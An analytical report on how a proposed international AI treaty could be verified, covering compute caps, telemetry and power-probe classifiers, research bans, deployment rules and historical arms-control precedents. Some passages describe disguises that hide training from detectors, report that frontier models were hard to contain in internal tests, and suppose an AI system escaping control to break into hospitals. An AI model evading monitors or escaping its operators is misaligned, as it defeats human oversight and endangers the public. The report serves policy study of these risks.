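The low cap also weakens some of Scher and Thiergart's methods for showing that known chips are not doing a large training run. One method is to divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The slow connections can carry text to and from a finished model, but not the constant updates that chips exchange during a large run. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year and wouldn't require inspectors to see any code. It would stop thousands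 of chips from training a model together, but one pod of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in three months, so the pods would have to be much smaller to enforce this cap.

Another method is compute accounting. The operator declares every job, and inspectors repeat small samples of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too little chip time remains for a violation. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 1.3% of that, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the chip time. Repeated operations alone could create a discrepancy larger than 1.3%. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this sampling technique needs one to five years of development.

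Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could avoid most of these problems today by reading all the code that runs on the chips, though few operators would let them.

### Recognising training from power use

The software that Ansari credits with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings is a classifier, which infers what a chip is doing from measurements such as power use. Two other papers from 2026 begin to supply the missing tests against operators who disguise their work.

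In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that tells training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. It was 98.2% accurate across 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they invented disguises, eventually 20 families of them, and retrained the classifier to catch them. To test it on new disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training. It averaged 92% on the families it hadn't seen, but only 43% on the hardest, which mixes small training updates into ordinary inference (running a finished model).

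These readings come from the operator's own software, so a government could forge them. To avoid this, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four disguises, each time with a detector that had seen only the other three. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth was another way of mixing updates into inference, and its detection rate had a 95% confidence interval of 48–88%. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during each update raised this to 98–100%.

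The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, which would stretch a 12-day run to between 17 and 39 days. A determined government could probably tolerate that delay. The results come from a single type of chip, and the rule about power dips targets a disguise that its designers already knew, so a government's engineers might well find another. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whole data centres whose operator tries to hide training from an external meter, but it uses simulated power data.

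False alarms are also a problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If 10,000 chips were all doing permitted inference and inspectors took one reading from each, they would get about 300 false alarms. Correctly detecting training doesn't prove a violation either, since the draft allows small training runs. Inspectors still have to work out which chips belong to the same run and add up their operations.

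### Scoring the cap

The table scores the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP with today's instruments. The hidden site is assumed to have 1,000 H100s.

| Question | Declared data centre | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Countable unit | 1: there is a number, but parties could dispute what to count | 1: the same |
| 2. Trace visible from outside | 1: power use reveals heavy computation, but the operator could hide a run among permitted work | 1: monitors would find some sites of this size and miss others |
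| 3. Distinguishable from permitted activity | 1: inspectors have to classify many jobs and add them up | 0: once the operator wipes the records, the chips show no sign of what they computed |
| 4. Access without exposing secrets | 0: a detailed check requires code or data | 0: the same, and the site may be military |
| 5. Detection in time | 1: a large facility could finish a run in hours, but inspectors are already there | 0: the run could finish before anyone found the site |
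| Total | 4 (medium) | 2 (low) |

External power meters don't solve the access problem in question 4. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models. Mature cryptographic checks could raise the score on question 4 to 2, bringing the total for declared data centres to 6, but at hidden sites they would work only if the operator cooperated. Chips with tamper-resistant logs could preserve evidence at hidden sites and raise the total there to 3, which is still low. With today's instruments, declared data centres would also fall into the low class if they lost one point, so the forecast should use both classes.

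Hidden sites don't need their own base rate, because almost any government that did a prohibited run at one would also be breaking the limit on undeclared chips. The only exception is a group of 16 or fewer chips that runs for two years. So the chance that a party keeps the cap at hidden sites is at least about as high as the chance that it has no hidden group of chips. Multiplying the two chances would treat them as independent and count the same cheating twice.

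### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent for declared data centres is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and other governments had to infer a test's size, as they would a training run's. The treaty would get about 7 points on the five questions, so it was easier to check than a training cap, though both are in the medium class. Seismographs around the world could detect any explosion of that size, but not measure it exactly.

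The limit required little sacrifice. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his negotiators raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. The cap took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads first.

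American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

They derived A and B from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits waves well, so the same explosion looks larger from a distance. Analysts had known about this effect since the 1960s. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

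In 1976, American monitors began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and Jimmy Carter's administration complained privately to Moscow. A scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a site correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. In the 1980s, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact.

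Most of the technical evidence went against the accusations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed them on a failure to account for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put a similar number of American tests above the limit, and the study concluded that random error could explain all of them. Van der Vink directed that study, so it and his later article are not independent of each other. But the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to clear the Soviet Union, also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

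In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one explosion at the other's test site. The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with measurements from a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does so indicates the yield. In Nevada, the cable method reportedly put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismographs put it at 140. American officials said the test was below the limit, which was quite plausible because the cable method had an error of about 30%.

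A new protocol then provided for seismic monitoring and on-site measurement of large tests. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of the joint experiments led to ratification in December 1990. Earlier that year, in its annual report, the American government had stopped calling the Soviet violations likely.

### Measurement error near a threshold

In the 1980s, American officials said their seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true value. A Pentagon official told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore "with 95 percent probability" be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a 300-kiloton test would have only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. The chance that two such tests would both measure 150 or less is 1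 in 1,600.

The table shows how often inspectors would raise an alarm if they could estimate the size of training runs equally well and their errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column is for a more accurate method, with a factor of 1.3.

| True size of run | Factor of 2, alarm above the cap | Factor of 2, alarm above twice the cap | Factor of 1.3, alarm above 1.3 times the cap |
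|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²³ FLOP (legal) | 26% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (legal) | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (violation) | 87% | 21% | 86% |
| 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (violation) | 97.5% | 50% | 99.9% |

If developers did 50 legal runs of 8 × 10²³ FLOP in a year and one illegal run of 1.5 × 10²⁴, an alarm set at the cap would produce about 13 false accusations, and only about one alarm in 16 would be genuine. Setting the alarm at twice the cap would nearly eliminate false accusations but miss the violation 79% of the time. Reducing both errors would require better measurement.

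Random errors at least make repeated cheating risky. With the alarm set at twice the cap, a party that carried out five training runs of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have a 69% chance of setting it off at least once. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, also helps by narrowing the error to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

None of this corrects a systematic error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. Suppose inspectors calculate a run's size from its duration and assume 50% utilisation, but the chips achieve only 35%. They will overestimate every run by 43%, and a legal run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP will appear to be 1.14 × 10²⁴. If they assume too low a utilisation, a party that knows this can exceed the cap without much risk. The remedy, which the United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to adopt, is to calibrate on a case of known size.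 An operator could do a training run while inspectors watched both the code and the meters.

The negotiators of the 1974 treaty also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a cause for concern but not a violation, because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, and the forecaster should apply it when counting violations.

### Compliance rates for capped quantities

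The 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty extended that limit to explosions for purposes such as excavation. The United States had stopped such explosions in 1973, so only the Soviet Union counts as able to violate the 1976 treaty. Adding the two parties to the 1974 treaty gives three cases. The table also shows the result when the five parties to the Washington Naval Treaty are included, because that treaty capped ship tonnage, which rivals also had to estimate.

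| Unit | Cases | Kept, if the Soviet Union complied with the 1974 limit | Kept, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party under a cap on explosions | 3 | 3 (100%) | 2 (67%) |
| Party under a cap on explosions or tonnage | 8 | 5 (63%) | 4 (50%) |
| Underground explosion, 1976–1990 | About 500 | About 500 (100%) | About 490 (98%) |

The last row assumes that all ten suspicious Soviet tests were violations. Many of the other tests it counts were far below the limit.

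A forecaster who relied on official American findings in 1985 would have used the right-hand column, while one who relied on the later technical studies would use the left. The columns differ only because a seismic formula was corrected. A forecaster who is 90% confident that the Soviet Union complied could count 2.9 of the three parties as compliant, or 97%. It is better to report the range of 67% to 100% as well, because the single figure doesn't show how much the rate depends on one disputed case. Even the 67% figure favours the United States by counting it as compliant. If every best estimate above 150 kilotons counted as a violation, both countries would have broken the 1974 limit and the rate would be 33%.

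The row that includes the naval treaty is probably the better starting point for an AI cap. The 150-kiloton limit required neither side to give up much, whereas the naval treaty made governments scrap dozens of large warships. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would likewise prohibit runs of a size developers were already doing in 2025. That suggests a rate of 50–63% for declared data centres, before any adjustment for training runs being harder to check than explosions.

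## Bans on algorithmic research

A training cap limits how much computation developers use, but better algorithms let them get more out of it. For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods of training a model across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities
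- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

A division of the treaty's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the division's reviewers. They could not do prohibited research or support it elsewhere by funding, teaching or publishing it, and they would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing it. The division could move activities between the two classes, so a forecaster should say which version of the classification the forecast assumes.

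If the duty to stop everyone is read literally, a government breaks the ban whenever a student tests a prohibited idea on a home computer. This will almost certainly happen somewhere in a large country, so it is more useful to forecast whether the government itself will conduct prohibited research or knowingly tolerate it.

### Why a compute cap would not hold alone

The computation needed for a given ability falls roughly threefold each year, but progress can also come in jumps. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. After another jump of that size, two or three H100s could do what now takes sixteen, and monitors might get no warning.

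Researchers might also find an approach that differs from today's deep learning and needs far less computation. Counting chips would then reveal little about what anyone could build. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, but they think a halt would fail without such restrictions.

### How much computation the research needs

A research ban is easier to check if the research requires many chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware used for each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

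The transformer's inventors, for example, ran all their experiments on one machine with eight older chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed assumed for the training cap, sixteen H100s could repeat them in about 42 minutes.

Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, acknowledges that these figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. They also exclude the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and monitors could sometimes find that much hardware.

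Testing algorithmic ideas properly may take far more computation than coming up with them. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefit grows with computation, above all the switch to transformers. This result relies on extrapolation, since the largest transformer in their scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters.

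Monitoring large data centres can stop a government from using an algorithmic discovery there without stopping its researchers from making it. The transformer's inventors discovered it with eight chips, though most of its benefit appeared later on much bigger machines. If the most valuable ideas can be proven only at scale, a secret team would eventually need a large data centre, which is easier to find.

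Past research may also be a poor guide to research under a treaty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their computing budgets kept growing. Under a lasting limit on computing, they might instead look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

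### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the fullest study of how to verify such a ban, though it leaves open exactly which research to ban. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established AI company, and academics or small groups working on their own. It lists 28 mechanisms in four groups.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
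|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI tools that read all code and report only suspected violations, resident auditors, signed statements from several employees |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, scanning what users ask AI models to do, letting chips run only approved models |
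| Spread of dangerous knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research, keeping such AI from spreading, protecting existing algorithmic secrets |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, aren't verification in the usual sense, but they would still give other governments more confidence.

Governments could soon start using whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements. Rewarding informants has a precedent in the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements are cheap but would do little against a competent adversary. Most methods of checking what chips are doing need substantial research before governments could use them.

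One of the most useful verification mechanisms is reviewing training code for unfamiliar methods. A secret team that finds a better algorithm will want to use it on as many chips as possible, and most large groups of chips would be in declared data centres, where inspectors could notice a method that nobody had published or approved. They couldn't do this in secret data centres, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

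The draft treaty also limits inspections of suspected sites to 20 a year in each country, so inspectors would need good intelligence before requesting a visit.

It helps that few people can do this research. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, and the draft treaty suggests that hundreds are critical to frontier development. Criminal penalties and the loss of investment would discourage many of them. Scher expects total effort to fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate informal and speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

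Even if the estimate is right, it may not be very reassuring. If 30,000 people do such research today, 1–10% of that effort equals the work of 300 to 3,000 people, which could be enough for a serious project. The estimate also describes worldwide effort rather than the behaviour of any one government, and a government that wanted to cheat could exempt its own researchers from prosecution.

Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The paper doesn't estimate how often any mechanism would catch a violation, so a forecaster can use it to score a provision but not to calculate a detection rate.

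### Three versions of the ban

The wording of a research ban can change its score dramatically. The table compares three versions, using today's instruments:

- **Broad ban:** no party conducts research that would materially advance general-purpose AI.
- **Large experiments:** no declared data centre performs a training run above 10²² FLOP with a method that is not on an agreed list.
- **Publication:** no journal or conference on an agreed list publishes a paper without clearance from the technical body.

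| Question | Broad ban | Large experiments | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Countable unit | 0: it depends on "materially advance" | 1: there is a number and a list, but parties could dispute whether a modified method is new | 2: each paper either has clearance or doesn't |
| 2. Trace visible from outside | 0: a few chips in an office are enough for much of the work | 1: power use reveals heavy computation, but the operator could hide an experiment among permitted work | 2: publication is public |
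| 3. Distinguishable from permitted activity | 1: an expert who read the code could often tell | 1: inspectors have to compare the code with the list | 2: anyone can look up the clearance |
| 4. Access without exposing secrets | 0: the ideas are the secret | 0: inspectors need the code | 2: there is nothing to inspect |
| 5. Detection in time | 0: nobody can confiscate an idea | 1: the team would still need time to use what it learned | 0: rivals can use the result at once |
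| Total | 1 (low) | 4 (medium) | 8 (high) |

Two of these provisions would change class if they lost one point. The ban on large experiments would fall to low. A ban on unapproved publication anywhere, including personal websites, would lose a point on the first question and fall to medium.

Mature instruments would help the second version most. If AI tools could read the code and report only violations, that version might gain 2 points on question 4, for a total of 6. The broad ban would probably stay in the low class, because such tools can't read code that a government keeps in a secret laboratory.

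Each redraft covers less of the original goal. Going by Barnett's figures, a ban on experiments above 10²² FLOP would probably have allowed at least half of past innovations, since about half needed no more than 10²¹ FLOP. The publication rule would slow the spread of research but wouldn't stop any of it. It could even help a covert project by leaving analysts fewer papers to study. The IAEA studies scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI.

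Parties would probably comply with the publication rule anyway, because a government trying to get ahead in secret would not want to publish its results. The ban on large experiments should use the same base rate as the training cap at declared data centres, since the same inspectors would check the same computers and the two outcomes would be closely linked, but the broad ban needs a different base rate.

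### The Biological Weapons Convention

The closest precedent with a long record is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, its parties promised never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The ban also covers germs and toxins for which there is "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

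This makes violations hard to recognise. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that it still had difficulty separating some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work the convention would prohibit. The convention would get about 2 points on the five questions, one because detailed examination can sometimes reveal the purpose of the work, and one because states could admit inspectors to some buildings without giving away military or commercial secrets. A coder who didn't know the convention's history would probably still put it in the low class.

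The Biological Weapons Convention has no routine inspections. A draft protocol would have created an organisation to visit declared facilities and investigate suspicious ones, but the reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that in early 2001 governments still disagreed about the scope of the visits. They are still discussing the problem, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that a working group on strengthening the convention ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report.

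Parties have committed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but the commitment is only political, and just over 110 of the 186 parties sent reports in 2024. The State Department complains that the reports from Russia have consistently contained nothing new and have never revealed the military sites where Russia tests biological agents.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but kept a large weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. The American government formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in 1984. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much more, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme in 1992, 17 years after the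 convention took effect. The American accusation was correct, although American accusations about Soviet nuclear tests were probably wrong.

In its 2025 report, the U.S. State Department found that Russia and North Korea had violated the convention. It raised concerns about China and Iran but did not find that either country had done so. The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019) explains that a "compliance concern" means the government has not yet determined whether a violation occurred.

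These lists change over time. According to the Arms Control Association, an earlier American report named six countries as having or seeking biological weapons: the same four plus Cuba and Syria. A forecaster counting parties to the convention would leave out Syria because it had signed but not ratified.

### Compliance rates from 99% to zero

A forecaster could avoid picking out the tempted parties in hindsight by counting every party that had an offensive biological weapons programme between the end of the Second World War and 1972, when the convention opened for signature. The seven are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and, according to American assessments, China and North Korea.

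The four Western countries gave up their programmes before joining the convention, so it required them to give up little more. The last row excludes them. Russia and the Soviet Union count as one party throughout.

| Unit | Cases | Kept, counting only official findings of violation | Kept, also counting China and Iran as violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 186 | 184 (98.9%) | 182 (97.8%) |
| Party with a programme between 1945 and 1972 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 4 (57%) |
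| Party that still had a programme when it joined | 3 | 1 (33%) | 0 (0%) |

If a forecaster used the middle column for the United States and China and treated their decisions as independent, the chance that both keep a research ban would be 98% with the first row, 51% with the second and 11% with the third.

As with nuclear safeguards, the rate for all parties is a poor guide to states with something to hide. The third row is closest to the situation of the United States and China, since both would have to stop active research. But it contains only three cases, and the result for China depends on an assessment that its programme lasted until at least the late 1980s, several years after China joined in 1984.

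The second row is a reasonable compromise, but its rule misses states that became tempted after joining, such as South Africa, which started a covert programme in the 1980s. Most of the findings also come from a single government, which reports that it has complied fully, though Russia disputes this.

### Why there are so few research bans to count

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows why better matches are scarce. It prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from developing several kinds of missile defence, including systems based at sea or in space. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that this ban applied only once a system left the laboratory for field tests. An important reason was that neither side could easily check what happened in the other's laboratories.

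When the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty had a 30-year compliance record on radars, interceptors and field tests. It had none on laboratory research, which it did not ban. The 1963 test ban likewise has no compliance record on underground tests, because it does not ban them.

The Biological Weapons Convention comes close to banning research, but its main article prohibits developing weapons without mentioning research, so governments can argue about when research becomes development. The broad AI ban would apply earlier, when a few people are testing an idea.

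There seems to be no good set of past treaties that banned research itself. Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, for example, biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. But these restrictions were voluntary guidelines, not an agreement between rival governments.

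### Why the match may be too pessimistic

An AI treaty could have much stronger checks than the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would already be in the large data centres where a secret team would want to test and use its best ideas. By contrast, when a Soviet biologist developed a new strain of anthrax, the state could produce it in its own factories with no foreign inspectors present.

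Leaks are also more likely than they were in the Soviet Union, which could keep scientists in closed institutes and stop them from travelling. AI researchers often change employers, and many know their foreign colleagues personally. Some researchers fear superintelligence, so they may be more willing to report a secret project, especially if another country offers their families asylum. If a few hundred researchers matter most, intelligence agencies could notice when fifty of them leave their jobs and stop answering messages.

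These arguments are stronger for some countries than for others. An American company would find it difficult to keep a project secret, but the Chinese or American military could recruit people with security clearances, isolate them and punish disclosure. The Soviet case suggests that a secret military project can last for well over a decade.

### Why the match may be too optimistic

The arguments about leaks and scarce experts assume that people do the research, but this is changing quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research and development work AI did while people supervised only at a high level. The share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark for reproducing research results on which AI systems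 succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly fifteen months later.

AI systems that do research are easy to copy and do not defect. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at AI research at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If so, a thousandth of that computing power could support thousands, more than the hundreds of people who matter most to AI research today. Whistleblower rewards, interviews and signed statements are among the few verification mechanisms that governments could use soon, and all three depend on people.

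Automation would help inspectors in one respect, because governments can read an AI system's messages and records with fewer legal and moral objections than they would face in monitoring people. But they can do this only on chips they know about.

A shortage of computing power could still hold back a secret project, since even an automated researcher has to test its ideas. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. In one small test, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that giving an AI research agent eight H100s instead of older chips didn't improve its papers. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, which suggests that the agent's weak experiment design mattered more than its hardware. Better agents might reach the limits of their hardware sooner.

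The reward for cheating is probably also larger than it was for biological weapons, which are hard to control on a battlefield. The United States gave them up in 1969, before any treaty required it. Chan and colleagues warn that automated research could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. On one set of estimates, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. A government that believed this would have much more to gain from a secret laboratory than the Soviet Union did.

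For a broad ban that takes effect in the next few years, these reasons for pessimism seem stronger than the reasons for optimism. A forecaster could start from the 57–71% in the second row of the table and lower it, with larger cuts for later years as AI systems take over more of the research.

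## Deployment rules for public, internal and military use

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains little about deployment, so the three rules scored here have invented wording:

- **Public release:** no company releases a model to the public until it has passed an agreed set of tests.
- **Internal use:** no company or government agency uses an unreleased model for AI research until it has passed the same tests.
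- **Military use:** no armed force starts a major military operation without a human decision.

With today's instruments, they score as follows.

| Question | Public release | Internal use | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Countable unit | 1: the tests are on a list, but parties could dispute whether a preview for selected customers is a release | 1: the tests are the same, but parties could dispute what counts as use | 0: it depends on "major" and on what the human has to do |
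| 2. Trace visible from outside | 2: a release is public | 0: the model never leaves the company's or agency's own computers | 0: an attack looks the same whoever chose the target |
| 3. Distinguishable from permitted activity | 1: outsiders can repeat the tests, with time and expertise | 1: detailed logs would show which model staff used | 0: a log can show that an officer clicked "approve", but not whether she made the decision |
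| 4. Access without exposing secrets | 1: testers can question a model without seeing its code, but some tests involve military secrets | 0: inspectors would have to see the organisation's most valuable work | 0: inspectors would have to see how an army commands its forces |
| 5. Detection in time | 1: a company can switch off a model it hosts, but can't recall one that people have downloaded | 0: the model is useful from the first day | 0: the operation has already begun |
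| Total | 6 (medium) | 2 (low) | 0 (low) |

### Visible releases and invisible use

Anyone can see that a company has released a model. A rule that only required the company to publish a test report before the release would score about 8, in the high class, because anyone could check for the report.

Judging the quality of the tests is much harder. A company could give its evaluators too little time, or test a weaker version than the one it sells. Outsiders can repeat the tests after the release and would probably expose an outright false claim. But a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities also depends on how hard the tester tries to elicit them, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether it passed.

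A company can keep even the existence of a model secret. In November 2026 Axios, drawing on insiders, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Satellites and power meters would not have revealed this, since even a good classifier that can tell training from inference doesn't identify which model is running.

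According to Axios, staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A strict release rule without a rule on internal use would encourage this. A company whose model failed the tests could still use it for in-house research without breaking the release rule. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. As with declared and undeclared chips, a forecaster shouldn't treat compliance with the release rule, which is easy to check, as evidence of compliance with the internal-use rule.

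If engineers perfected chips that run only approved models, the internal rule could gain 2 points on question 4 in declared data centres. That would bring the rule's score to 4, just inside the medium class. Better instruments would do little to make the military rule easier to verify, because armed forces would have to install them in their command systems and let a rival read the results.

### What the United States and China said in 2026

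The two governments made statements on two subjects, an incident channel and human control, and the statements differ in status.

**The incident channel.** Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September. Economic officials had already met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) then announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements side by side. In those passages, neither government defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or mentioned any means of checking.

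Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the AI channel between the US and China would be a direct one for serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as planned.

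**Human control.** Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions "other safeguards" but no means of checking. The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military use. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

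| Subject | Who has confirmed it | Status | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | Agreed in September; still described as planned in mid-November | None stated |
| Exchange on testing before release | Bessent | An expectation | None stated |
| AI in general under human control | Xinhua, reporting Xi's remarks | A statement of what both countries should do | None stated |
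| Humans in military decisions | Bessent | An oral understanding, as one side describes it | None stated |

A forecaster can't yet treat the military understanding as a provision, because its content is unclear. In one interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that picked its own target during a battle a general had ordered would violate the first version but probably not the third.

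A stricter text does not seem close either. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### How a missed notice could come to light

If the channel opens and each government promises to report serious AI incidents promptly, whether anyone would notice a missing report depends on where the damage occurs.

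If a Chinese AI system escaped its operators' control and broke into American hospitals, the hospitals would notice. Investigators could examine the hospitals' computers, trace the attack and compare its date with the channel's log. A duty to report such incidents would get about 5 points. If the system escaped its test environment but its operators stopped it inside the building, the duty to report would get about 2, because people outside might never find out.

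A contained incident could still surface later through a whistleblower, a journalist, a defector or reports required by domestic law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which creates a dated record that someone could compare with the log.

Proving a violation requires showing that the incident happened and that the government knew about it. The government could say, perhaps truthfully, that the company never told it. The incident must also meet the definition of a reportable one, which can be disputed. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. Under a 1986 convention, states must report nuclear accidents whose fallout could matter for safety in another country.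 The levels in Europe were harmless, so even someone who was sure of the source could dispute whether Russia had to report it.

A notice can also fail after it is sent. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

### A ban on use: the 1925 Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. A release rule similarly lets a company build and keep a model but not release it. The protocol doesn't provide for inspections, but victims' injuries can be evidence of a gas attack. In 1984, a United Nations team found that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used in the war between Iraq and Iran. The protocol's ban on gas would score about 6, the same as the release rule.

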